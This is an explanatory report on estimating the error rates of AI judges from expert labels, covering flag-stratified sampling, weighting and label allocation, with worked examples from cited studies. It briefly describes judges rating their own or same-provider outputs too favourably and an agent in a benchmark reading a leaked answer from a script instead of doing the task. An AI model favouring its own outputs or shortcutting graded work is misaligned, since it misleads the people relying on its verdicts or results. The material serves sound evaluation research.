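# Allocating expert labels across compared AI models and testing whether a judge's errors differ between them

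## What expert labels reveal about a judge's errors

An automated judge is a program, usually a large language model, that reads the outputs of other AI models and marks each one as a failure or not. A failure might be dangerous medical advice in one evaluation and a breach of a content policy in another. Developers and researchers use judges because qualified people are too slow and too expensive to read everything. They often report the share of outputs that the judge flags as if it were the share that failed, but judges make mistakes. Experts can check some of the verdicts, perhaps a few hundred out of many thousands. To compare models, researchers then have to use those checks to estimate how often the judge errs and whether it errs equally often on every model. Epidemiologists faced the same problem decades ago with screening tests and medical records, and most of the vocabulary comes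 from them.

Consider a judge that screens 10,000 outputs from each of two models, A and B, with a budget of about 300 expert labels per model. An expert label is a qualified person's verdict on one output, and for now it counts as the truth. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% for A and 1% for B, and the judge catches 80% of each model's failures and wrongly flags 5% of each model's acceptable outputs. A real evaluator wouldn't know these rates at the start and would see only the flag rates, 8.75% for A and 5.75% for B.

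### The four-cell table

Crossing the judge's verdict with the expert's gives four counts. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, lay out the table for algorithms that search insurance claims for patients with a given disease, and it carries over to AI judges unchanged. If experts could label all 20,000 outputs in the example, they would find this:

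| Judge's verdict | Experts: failure | Experts: acceptable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Model A, unflagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Model B, flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Model B, unflagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Reading down the columns gives the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, which is 80% for both A (400 of 500) and B (80 of 100). Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves unflagged, which is 95% for both. False positives are acceptable outputs that the judge flags, and false negatives are failures that it misses.

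Reading across the rows shows how reliable each verdict is. Flag precision, the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, is 46% for A and 14% for B. The missed-failure share, the share of unflagged outputs that are failures, is 1.1% for A and 0.2% for B.

Experts' labels bear on the rows more directly than on the columns. An evaluator knows which outputs the judge flagged and can draw from either pile, but nobody can draw from the pile of true failures before someone has found them. Take a validation subsample (the outputs that get expert labels as well as judge verdicts) of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged outputs from A. Because the evaluator chose both numbers, this is a flag-stratified sample. On average it contains about 69 failures among the flagged outputs and between one and two among the unflagged. Anyone who computed sensitivity straight from those counts would get 98%, and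 specificity would come out at 65%. Both are badly wrong, because the sample holds far more flagged outputs than A really produces. The remedy is to weight each row by its true size. With $f$ for the flag rate, $v$ for flag precision and $m$ for the missed-failure share,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f v}{f v + (1-f)\,m}$$

which for A is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.010), or 80% again.

The weighting removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on very few outputs. If the experts find one failure among the 150 unflagged outputs, the estimated sensitivity is 87%; if they find three, it is 69%. The division of labels between flagged and unflagged outputs therefore matters a good deal.

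*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.4-nano as a judge to flag overconfident clinical answers, meaning firm diagnoses or treatment plans given on insufficient information. Clinicians reviewed two sets of answers, but these contained too few failures to measure the judge's sensitivity. Afrasyab then assembled a third set of 72 answers, chosen by the kind of question and prompt without regard to any judge's verdict. The clinicians could rate 66 of them and found six failures by majority. The judge had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% confidence interval starting at 61%. Its specificity was 55%, so it had also flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers, and only 18% of the answers it flagged were failures.

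### Why unequal precision proves little

In the running example, the judge has the same error rates on both models, but its flags are right 46% of the time on A and 14% on B. This is because B has only a fifth as many failures to catch and slightly more acceptable outputs to flag by mistake (9,900 against 9,500).

The dependence is easy to see in odds. Ii and colleagues show that the odds that a flagged case is a real failure equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Here the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. A's odds of failure are 5 to 95 before the flag and 80 to 95 after it, a probability of 46%. B's are 1 to 99 before the flag and 16 to 99 after it, a probability of 14%.

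The effect is large with real judges too. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% were policy violations. The judge caught 76% of the violations with a specificity of 85%, and 32% of its flags were correct. If the violation rate were 1% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only 5% of its flags would be correct.

If an auditor checks 100 of the judge's flags for each of two models and upholds 46 for one and 14 for the other, the gap may arise only because the models fail at different rates. It does not establish differential error, which means that the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the models.

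Equal precision is no reassurance either. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined an automatic scorer of claims that language models make about invented films, cities and scientists. The groups under comparison were prompts rather than models, and the reference labels came from another language model, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure any judge against experts. Under a prompt that left the model to answer spontaneously, 27 of 34 flags held up; under one that confidently insisted the thing existed, 20 of 25 did. Precision was thus 79% and 80%. Specificity was 67% and 82%. The first prompt drew more unsupported claims, and that made up for the scorer's extra false alarms. (With 21 and 28 acceptable responses behind the two figures, the gap in specificity could be chance, and Crayton's test across all six prompts did not reject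 equal false-positive rates.)

Labels of flagged outputs alone also cannot show what share of failures a judge misses. Precision depends on sensitivity and specificity only through the likelihood ratio. A judge that caught 40% of A's failures and wrongly flagged 2.5% of A's acceptable outputs would therefore have the same 46% precision as the judge in the example but miss three times as many failures.

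### Correcting a flag rate

The flag rate mixes caught failures with false alarms. Writing $\pi$ for the failure rate, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity,

$$f = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed this correction for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. It gives a failure rate of (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5% for A and (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1% for B. The denominator is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When J is zero, the judge does no better than chance and its flag rate carries no information about the failure rate.

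Lee and colleagues also show when an uncorrected rate is too high or too low. Restated for failures, their result is that the flag rate is too high when the true failure rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. In the example this threshold is 20%, so the judge overstates the failure rate of any model that fails less often than that.

The formula is exact when the judge's error rates are known exactly, but it is sensitive to small errors in them. If we estimate specificity from the labels as 94% when it is really 95%, B's corrected failure rate is −0.3%, which is impossible. If we estimate it as 96%, the corrected rate is 2.3%, more than double the true rate. This happens because B rarely fails, so nearly all of its flags are false alarms. The correction subtracts the expected false alarms from the total flags, and even a small error in the expected number is large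 compared with the few real failures.

### The error in a reported difference

A comparison needs a difference, and the error in a difference follows from counting. Flags are caught failures plus false positives. Failures are caught failures plus false negatives. Subtract, and the flag rate exceeds the failure rate by

$$b = \frac{\text{false positives} - \text{false negatives}}{\text{outputs}}$$

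which is the judge's signed error on that model. The reported difference between two models is therefore off by the difference between their signed errors, $b_A - b_B$. Crayton sets the identity out for AI evaluations and notes that epidemiologists have known its general form since the 1950s.

The signed error is (475 − 100) / 10,000, or +3.75 points, for A and (495 − 20) / 10,000, or +4.75 points, for B. The flag rates therefore differ by 3 points, while the true failure rates differ by 4. The judge has the same error rates on both models, so there is no differential error, but the signed errors differ because A and B produce different mixtures of good and bad outputs. Collot and colleagues note that when sensitivity and specificity are equal across models, the judge shrinks every true difference by the factor J, here 0.75. The models keep their order, but the ratio of their failure rates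 is distorted much more than the difference, since A fails five times as often as B but draws only one and a half times as many flags.

Differential error can even reverse the models' ranking. If specificity on B falls to 90% and nothing else changes, the judge wrongly flags 990 of B's outputs, and B's flag rate rises to 10.7%. B then looks worse than the other model by two percentage points, although it fails a fifth as often.

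An equal-sized loss of sensitivity distorts the comparison far less. If the judge caught only 75% of A's failures, it would flag 25 fewer of A's 10,000 outputs, which would lower A's measured failure rate by a quarter of a percentage point. When failures are rare, small differences in specificity cause most of the error in a raw comparison, because specificity affects almost every output while sensitivity affects only the few failures.

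In Crayton's data, the distortion changed a conclusion. On 300 matched question-model pairs, the automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under a prompt expressing certainty than under a neutral one. The reference rater found 2.3 points more, with an interval that included zero. The scorer overstated the difference by 7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), even though its pooled F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 on a separate balanced sample.

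### Why a judge may err more on some models

A judge can misgrade answers because it shares mistakes with the model it is grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had guessed at random. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Such a judge passes a wrong answer when it made the same mistake, and fails a right answer to any question it got wrong itself. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and understated that of stronger ones.

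A judge with constant error rates can still underestimate the failure rate of models that fail often and overestimate it for models that rarely fail, as Lee and colleagues' crossing point implies. The tilt between weak and strong models is therefore not good evidence of differential error. The provider effect is better evidence, because models from the same company agreed more on their errors even after the analysis allowed for accuracy. The increase was modest, about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on a second leaderboard. A shared mistake is a false negative in the four-cell table, so a judge is expected to have lower sensitivity on models from its own company. These results come from multiple-choice questions, and a judge that applies a harm rubric may behave differently.

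In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins had judges give yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program could verify. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the output was their own. With a 50% increase, a judge that misses 20% of other models' failures would miss 30% of its own. Hiding the models' names seems to help little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect.

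A judge's errors may also differ between models that its developer did not make. Afrasyab had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rescore the same clinical answers. The first judge's flag rate exceeded the second's by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 5 points for Grok 4.3, and neither model comes from the first judge's developer. If the second judge were always right, those gaps would be the first judge's signed errors, and its comparison of the two models would be off by 49 points. Clinicians agreed with the second judge on all 46 disputed answers they could rate. False alarms by the first judge therefore probably explain much of the excess, but 46 answers spread over four models are too few to establish the size of the gap for any one model.

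### Two uses for the same labels

Expert labels can be used to correct each model's estimated failure rate and to check whether one correction fits all the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes these uses, and they have different sampling requirements.

Estimating a model's failure rate requires expert labels only for that model. The rate is $f v + (1-f)\,m$, the two rows of the table weighted by their sizes. This is a form of model-specific calibration, which needs a new set of labels for every model. Shared calibration corrects every model with one set of error rates, so it needs fewer labels, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same for every model. In the earlier example, specificity is 95% on A and 90% on B. Correcting B's flag rate with A's error rates gives a failure rate of 7.6%, when the true rate is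 1%. The uncorrected flag rates already made B look worse than A by 2 points, although B is better, and this correction widens the gap to 2.6 points. Using B's own error rates gives (0.107 − 0.10) / 0.70, which is the correct 1%.

Checking whether the judge's error rates are equal across models requires estimating its sensitivity and specificity on each model separately. Specificity is easier to estimate because acceptable outputs are plentiful. Estimating sensitivity requires failed outputs, and 300 randomly chosen outputs from B contain three failures on average. Even if the judge flagged all three, the 95% interval for its sensitivity on B would run from 44% to 100%.

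## Splitting one model's labels between flagged and unflagged outputs

Random sampling finds few failures when failures are rare, so evaluators often spend much of their labelling budget on flagged outputs, where failures are more common. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., July 2026) used this approach to study judges that look for flaws in benchmarks. The benchmarks set AI agents multi-step tasks, such as repairing a software bug, and each attempt leaves a transcript of what the agent did. The team built "scanners", prompts that have a language model read a transcript and grade it for one kind of flaw. One flaw was in a CORE-Bench task that required an agent to train a model, plot the results and report the label of the orange line. The label was already in the plotting script, so the agent read it there and skipped the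 work.

The four scanners checked for leaked answers, broken tools, guessable answers, and unclear instructions about answer format. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four. A failure in this study is therefore a transcript that shows a flaw in the benchmark, and the expert labels are grades from human reviewers. Reviewers and scanners used the same scale from 0 to 3, on which 2 or 3 counted as a violation.

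### Planning for 100 violations

Mohl and colleagues worked out how many labels they needed for each of three purposes. Ruling out a high violation rate takes the fewest. If 5% of transcripts contained violations, a reviewer who catches a share $s$ of them would find none in $n$ transcripts with probability $(1 - 0.05s)^n$. This falls below 5% at 74 transcripts when $s$ is 80% and at 119 when $s$ is 50%, which the team rounds to 75 for human reviewers and 120 for scanners. (They also give 199 transcripts for ruling out a rate of 2.5% when $s$ is 50%. The formula gives 239 for that rate, and 199 for a rate of 3%.)

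Estimating a violation rate of up to 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 labels. Sensitivity takes the most labels to estimate, because only transcripts with violations can be used to measure it. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed violations, which would put the lower end of the interval near 78% if the true sensitivity is 85%. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, a random sample needs about 1,000 transcripts to include 100 violations.

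To avoid reading so many, the team sampled by flag. They aimed to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, as far as the scanners had produced enough of each. Reviewers labelled 742 transcripts in the test set and confirmed 62 cases of leaked answers, 20 of unclear format, 19 of guessable answers and 10 of broken tools. None of the four reached 100. For GPT-5.4 the results were:

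| Flaw | Confirmed violations, flagged | Confirmed violations, unflagged | Unweighted sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear format | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Guessable answers | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
| Broken tools | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had weighted sensitivities between 17% and 45%. Reviewers could read the scanners' output while grading the test set, which may have biased their grades towards the scanners' and made both models look better than they were.

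### Weighting each label by what it stands for

The unweighted figures, taken straight from the labelled transcripts, are too high because the sample contains too many flagged ones, as with model A earlier. The gap is widest for the unclear-format scanner. Its published error rates imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 40 of the 895 transcripts. Reviewers labelled 38 of those and 125 of the roughly 855 it did not flag.

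| Scanner's verdict | Reviewers: violation | Reviewers: no violation | All transcripts (approximate) | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 24 | 40 | 40 / 38 = 1.05 |
| Unflagged | 6 | 119 | 855 | 855 / 125 = 6.84 |

A violation that the scanner caught was almost certain to enter the sample, while one that it missed had about a one-in-seven chance. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each labelled transcript by the number of transcripts in its group divided by the number labelled. The 14 caught violations stand for about 15, and the 6 missed ones stand for 41. Sensitivity falls from 70% (14 of 20) to about 26% (15 / (15 + 41)), and specificity rises from 83% (119 of 143) to 97%. Mohl and colleagues weighted each benchmark separately and reported 25% and 97%.

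Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias, since doctors mostly verify positive tests. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses the example of a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Doctors checked the result by angiography, an X-ray of the arteries, in 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Among the patients they checked, the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14%. After weighting, these became 82% and 59%.

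The weights are correct only if the labelled outputs are a random sample from their pile. An evaluator can sample at random, but a hospital usually can't, because doctors may order angiography for the patients who look most ill. When Arifin and Yusof reanalysed the scans with a method that lets verification depend on the disease itself, they estimated sensitivity at 71%. An evaluator who chooses to label the unflagged outputs that look suspicious creates the same problem, and weighting by pile size won't correct it.

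As with model A, one or two missed failures can change a weighted estimate substantially. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) reanalysed a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a sensitivity of 100%, with no missed cases among the patients whom doctors had examined. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%. In a much larger heart study with 32 missed cases, changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the sensitivity by only about three points.

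The sensitivity estimate for GPT-5.4's scanner for guessable answers is fragile because it depends on a single missed violation among 50 unflagged labels. An exact 95% interval for 1 in 50 extends to 10.7%. If 10.7% of unflagged outputs were violations, the scanner's sensitivity would be roughly 70%, well below the reported lower limit of 80%.

### The failure rate does not need sensitivity

Evaluators who want only a model's failure rate can avoid much of this trouble, because the earlier formula for it uses just the flag rate $f$, flag precision $v$ and the missed-failure share $m$:

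$$\pi = f v + (1-f)\,m$$

For the unclear-format scanner, $f$ is 4.5%, $v$ is 14/38 or 37%, and $m$ is 6/125 or 4.8%. The violation rate is therefore about 1.6% + 4.6% = 6.2%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This estimate is usable, but the same labels narrow the scanner's sensitivity only to between 13% and 51%.

Estimating sensitivity and specificity from the weighted sample and putting them into the Rogan-Gladen correction would give the same 6.2%, since all three quantities come from the same four cells. Sensitivity and specificity are still worth estimating for their own sake, or to apply to other outputs that have no labels.

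In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) study the general version, in which the evaluator sorts outputs into several bands by the judge's score. They call the estimate a stratified human mean. The judge's scores help determine which outputs people read, but the averages contain only human verdicts. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the evaluator fixes the number of labels per band in advance and draws the outputs to label at random within each band.

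### The best split for each purpose

Suppose experts label $n_1$ flagged and $n_0$ unflagged outputs, and the total is fixed. Each quantity of interest then has a variance of the form

$$\frac{a}{n_1} + \frac{b}{n_0}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge and the model. One more flagged label reduces the variance by about $a/n_1^2$, and one fewer unflagged label raises it by about $b/n_0^2$. The best split makes these equal, so $n_1/n_0 = \sqrt{a/b}$.

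The judge has graded every output, so the flag rate is a count with no sampling error. For the failure rate, the variance is

$$\frac{f^2\,v(1-v)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-f)^2\,m(1-m)}{n_0}$$

and the best split is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0} = \frac{f\sqrt{v(1-v)}}{(1-f)\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

This is Neyman allocation, which gives each pile labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Larger piles and piles with more varied outputs therefore get more labels.

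Sensitivity is a ratio, which is awkward to handle directly. Its odds (caught failures divided by missed ones) are simpler:

$$\frac{Se}{1-Se} = \frac{f v}{(1-f)\,m}$$

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum, so the errors in $v$ and $m$ contribute separately. Arifin and Yusof give the variance of these log odds with three terms. One term is for uncertainty about the flag rate, and it drops out here because the flag rate is known. The other two are

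$$\frac{1-v}{v\,n_1} + \frac{1-m}{m\,n_0}$$

which gives a best split of

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-v)\,m}{v\,(1-m)}}$$

For specificity, the odds are correctly passed outputs divided by false alarms, or $(1-f)(1-m)$ over $f(1-v)$. The variance of their logarithm is

$$\frac{v}{(1-v)\,n_1} + \frac{m}{(1-m)\,n_0}$$

and the best split is exactly the reciprocal of the one for sensitivity. The two goals compete directly for labels. The evaluator learns about missed failures by reading unflagged outputs and about false alarms by reading flagged ones.

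Take a model with 10,000 outputs, of which the judge flags 5%. Suppose 60% of the flags are correct and 1% of the unflagged outputs are failures. Its failure rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95%, and the judge's sensitivity is 76% and its specificity 97.9%. The best ratio of flagged to unflagged labels is

- for the failure rate, 0.0245 / 0.0945 = 0.26
- for sensitivity, √(0.667 / 99) = 0.08
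- for specificity, √(1.5 / 0.0101) = 12.

With 300 labels, the precision of each estimate is roughly as follows. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.

| Split (flagged / unflagged) | Standard error of failure rate (points) | 95% interval for sensitivity | Standard error of specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for failure rate (62 / 238) | 0.69 | 47–92% | 0.32 |
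| Best for sensitivity (23 / 277) | 0.76 | 48–91% | 0.52 |
| Best for specificity (277 / 23) | 1.98 | 5–99% | 0.16 |
| Even (150 / 150) | 0.80 | 39–94% | 0.20 |
| In proportion to pile size (15 / 285) | 0.84 | 48–92% | 0.64 |

An even split needs 35% more labels than the best split to estimate the failure rate equally well, and 72% more for sensitivity or specificity. The best split for the failure rate is the most useful compromise here, since it needs only about 10% more labels to estimate sensitivity as well as the best split for sensitivity does. The best split for specificity is hard to justify unless specificity is the only question, because it halves an error that was already only a third of a point but leaves sensitivity almost unknown.

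Even the best interval for sensitivity is more than 40 percentage points wide because, at a missed-failure share of 1%, a sample of 277 unflagged outputs contains fewer than three missed failures on average. With so few, the intervals in the table are only approximate, and real estimates would vary widely from sample to sample, much as Cronin and Vickers describe.

### Why 100 confirmed failures may not be enough

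Mohl and colleagues' target of 100 violations assumes a random sample of all violations, which a flag-stratified sample doesn't provide, so the total can be misleading. With the example's error rates, an even split would reach 100 confirmed violations after about 328 labels, but 98 of them would come from flagged outputs and only one or two from unflagged ones. The 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 41% to 94%. A random sample with 100 violations would narrow the interval to about 68% to 84%, but would take about 2,500 labels.

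In a flag-stratified sample, the number to plan for is how many missed failures the experts will find. The term for unflagged labels in the variance formula is close to one divided by that number, and extra flagged labels do not reduce it. The scanners run on GPT-5.4 had 10, 6, 1 and 1 missed violations in the labelled sample. The interval for broken tools is so wide because the experts found only one missed violation there, and finding a second would have lowered the estimate from 74% to about 57%.

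The way Mohl and colleagues divided their labels did little harm. For unclear format, GPT-5.4 had raised so few flags that the ratio of flagged to unflagged labels was 38 to 125, or 0.30. Given the observed precision and missed-violation share, the best ratio for estimating sensitivity is 0.29. For leaked answers, the ratio was 0.67 when about 0.29 would have been best, but using the best ratio would have saved only about a tenth of the labels. The sensitivity intervals were wide mainly because missed violations were scarce.

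The heart-scan data show what a bad split costs. Doctors verified nearly ten times as many positive scans as negative ones, while the best ratio for estimating sensitivity was about 0.39. By the formula above, 84 angiograms in the best ratio would have estimated the scan's sensitivity as precisely as the actual 471. (The doctors were treating patients, of course, and had no reason to divide angiograms for a statistician's benefit.)

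### What earlier designs recommend

The same allocation problem arises in epidemiology. *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* (Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues, 1994) uses the same weighted estimator to derive the best split for estimating sensitivity. In one example, the disease affects 1% of people, and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. The best split puts 6.2% of the verified patients in the test-positive group, whereas sampling in proportion to group size would put 1.7% there. The log-odds formula also gives 6.2%.

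The better split saved Irwig and colleagues only 11% of the verifications. Savings were about 50% when sensitivity was 30%, and negligible when it was above 80%. When a test misses most cases, the missed ones are easier to find, and the few positive results in a proportional sample become the main source of error. If the test misses few cases, nearly all the error comes from the negative results, which already get most of the labels in a proportional sample.

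McNamee (2002), in *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity, specificity*, studied designs in which a cheap test sorts everyone and an expensive one then checks a sample. McNamee found that proportional sampling is nearly optimal for sensitivity in most cases when the disease is rare, but inefficient for specificity. The same pattern holds in the worked example, where the proportional split of 15 to 285 gives almost the same interval for sensitivity as the best split, but needs about 17 times as many labels to match the best split on specificity.

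McNamee also reports that the best design can include a smaller share of true cases than proportional sampling would, even when the goal is to estimate sensitivity. If 90% of the flags in the example were correct instead of 60%, the best design for sensitivity would take about 10 of its 300 labels from the flagged pile, against 15 under proportional sampling. The evaluator can already be fairly confident about a pile in which nearly every output is a failure, so more labels there would add little information. Evaluators commonly do the opposite and sample flags heavily to collect more failures.

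Evaluators can also use information about the outputs other than the flags. Obuchowski and Zhou (2002), in *Prospective studies of diagnostic test accuracy when disease prevalence is low*, consider sampling more heavily from subpopulations where the disease is more common, alone or together with sampling by test result. For a judge, those subpopulations might be kinds of prompt that often produce failures. The evaluator then has to weight each combination of prompt type and verdict separately, as Mohl and colleagues did for each benchmark. Evaluators can instead choose the numbers of failures and non-failures directly, but this requires a pilot sample because nobody knows the true labels beforehand.

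A comparison of two judges on the same outputs calls for another design. The difference between their sensitivities is

$$\frac{\text{failures only judge 1 flags} - \text{failures only judge 2 flags}}{\text{all failures}}$$

Failures that both judges catch, or both miss, cancel in the numerator, so the best design takes more labels where the judges disagree and fewer where they agree. False alarms that both judges raise cancel in the same way, so almost the same sample serves for comparing specificity. This largely removes the conflict between sensitivity and specificity that arises with a single judge. Mohl and colleagues' data would suit this design, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often disagreed about the same transcript, most of all about broken tools. The design doesn't work for comparing one judge's errors on two different models, because each output then has only one verdict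 and there are no disagreements to sample.

### Choosing a split before the labels exist

All three formulas use the flag precision and the missed-failure share, which the labels are meant to estimate, but rough guesses are often good enough. Suppose an evaluator plans the example's failure-rate estimate with a missed-failure share of 0.1% when it is really 1%. The evaluator then puts 135 labels on flagged outputs instead of 62, and the variance is 24% higher than with the best split. If the guess is 1% and the truth is 0.1%, the variance is 36% higher. With a tenfold error in the missed-failure share, the least certain number, the evaluator therefore needs about a quarter to a third more labels for the same precision.

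Guesses based on the judge's own confidence can increase error more. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had already checked for support in the cited evidence. They sorted each system's answers into ten bands by judge score and gave each allocation method 250 labels. Compared with proportional sampling, allocating labels by how uncertain the judge was in each band reduced mean squared error by 49.5% for one system at best and increased it by 71.7% for another at worst.

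The large reduction came from a system whose five lowest bands contained answers that people had all judged alike, so labels there were wasted. The increase came from a system whose judge was highly confident but often wrong. In its top band, the judge gave probabilities near 1 that the answers were supported, but people found only 77% of them supported. The allocation rule cut that band from 25 labels to 5. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of the 27 combinations of dataset, system and judge tested.

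The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no judge. An evaluator who assumes that almost all unflagged outputs are acceptable will label few of them, and so will probably not find the failures the judge missed, which would show the assumption is wrong.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which needs no guesses about the judge. With two piles and rare failures, it isn't the most efficient way to estimate the failure rate, and in the example it does slightly worse than an even split. But it is essentially never less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, while an even split can be much less precise. If the missed-failure share in the example were 20% instead of 1%, an even split would need about 70% more labels than a simple random sample to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

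## Using a pilot sample to set the numbers of failures and non-failures

An evaluator can choose how many true failures and non-failures the experts label, rather than how many flagged and unflagged outputs. This seems to suit the Rogan-Gladen correction, since only failures help estimate sensitivity and only non-failures help estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues propose a rule for setting the two numbers from a small pilot sample.

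They treat a correct answer as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. This report treats a failure as the positive class, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa. The share of all answers that their judge accepts is one minus the flag rate.

### From the pilot to the split

Restated for failures, the rule has five steps:

1. Experts label a pilot of about ten failures and ten non-failures.
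2. The evaluator estimates sensitivity as (failures caught + 1) / 12 and specificity as (non-failures passed + 1) / 12. This smoothing keeps a perfect score in the pilot from producing an error rate of zero.
3. The error ratio $\kappa$ is the estimated share of failures missed divided by the estimated share of non-failures wrongly flagged, or $(1-Se)/(1-Sp)$.
4. With $f$ for the flag rate, the number of failures to label for each non-failure is

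$$\frac{n_F}{n_N} = \frac{f}{1-f}\sqrt{\kappa}$$

5. Experts label more outputs until they reach these numbers, with at least the pilot's ten in each class.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of a model's outputs and the budget is 200 labels. In the pilot, the judge catches eight of the ten failures and passes all ten non-failures. The smoothed estimates of the judge's accuracy are 75% on failures and 92% on non-failures. $\kappa$ is then 3, and the rule gives 17 failures and 183 non-failures.

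The rule is meant to shorten the confidence interval for the corrected failure rate. With $\pi$ for the failure rate, $J$ for Youden's J and $N$ for the number of outputs that the judge graded, Lee and colleagues' variance formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{N} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_N} + \frac{\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_F}\right]$$

The first term is sampling error in the flag rate, which is negligible when the judge has graded many thousands of outputs. The other two come from the expert labels. When failures are rare, $\pi^2$ is tiny and nearly all of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate, so non-failures should get most of the labels. Medical surveys show the same pattern. In *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys*, which plans a survey for a prevalence of 28 in 1,045, specificity accounted for 97% of the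 variance due to diagnostic error.

### Checking the approximation

The split that minimises the variance exactly is

$$\frac{n_N}{n_F} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{Se(1-Se)}}$$

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive the same split and call it an "oracle" allocation because it uses rates that nobody knows in advance.

Lee and colleagues' rule is an approximation for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%. It uses the flag rate in place of the failure rate, because the two are close for such a judge. When failures are rare, the approximation can be poor, since even a small false-alarm rate can add as many false flags as there are failures.

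With a flag rate of 5%, a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 75%, the true failure rate is 0.02 / 0.72 = 2.8%. Even with these exact error rates, the rule gives 6.6 non-failures per failure, while the exact formula gives 13.8. Most of the gap arises because the rule uses the flag rate in place of the true failure rate. With 2.8% instead of 5%, the rule would give 12.1.

The mistake adds little variance, because once non-failures have most of the labels, moving a few more to them hardly changes it. At 6.6 to 1 the variance is only about 4% higher than at the best split, whereas an even split would make it 75% higher. For model B from the first section, which fails 1% of the time, the rule gives 8 non-failures per failure when 54 would be best, but the variance is only 8% above the minimum.

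The pilot also adds error. With ten non-failures, and one success and one failure added to the counts, the estimated specificity can't exceed 11/12, or 92%, however good the judge is. In the example, this limit shifts the split towards non-failures, to about 11 to 1, which happens to cancel much of the error from the flag rate.

### Simulated and real results

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Each simulation used 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels, and they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 failure rates from 0% to 100%. The method's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few failure rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The adaptive split gave shorter intervals than an even split. At a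 failure rate of 10%, the variance formula gives a margin of about ±9.7 points for 100 failures and 100 non-failures, and about ±8.4 points for the 50 failures and 150 non-failures that the rule would choose.

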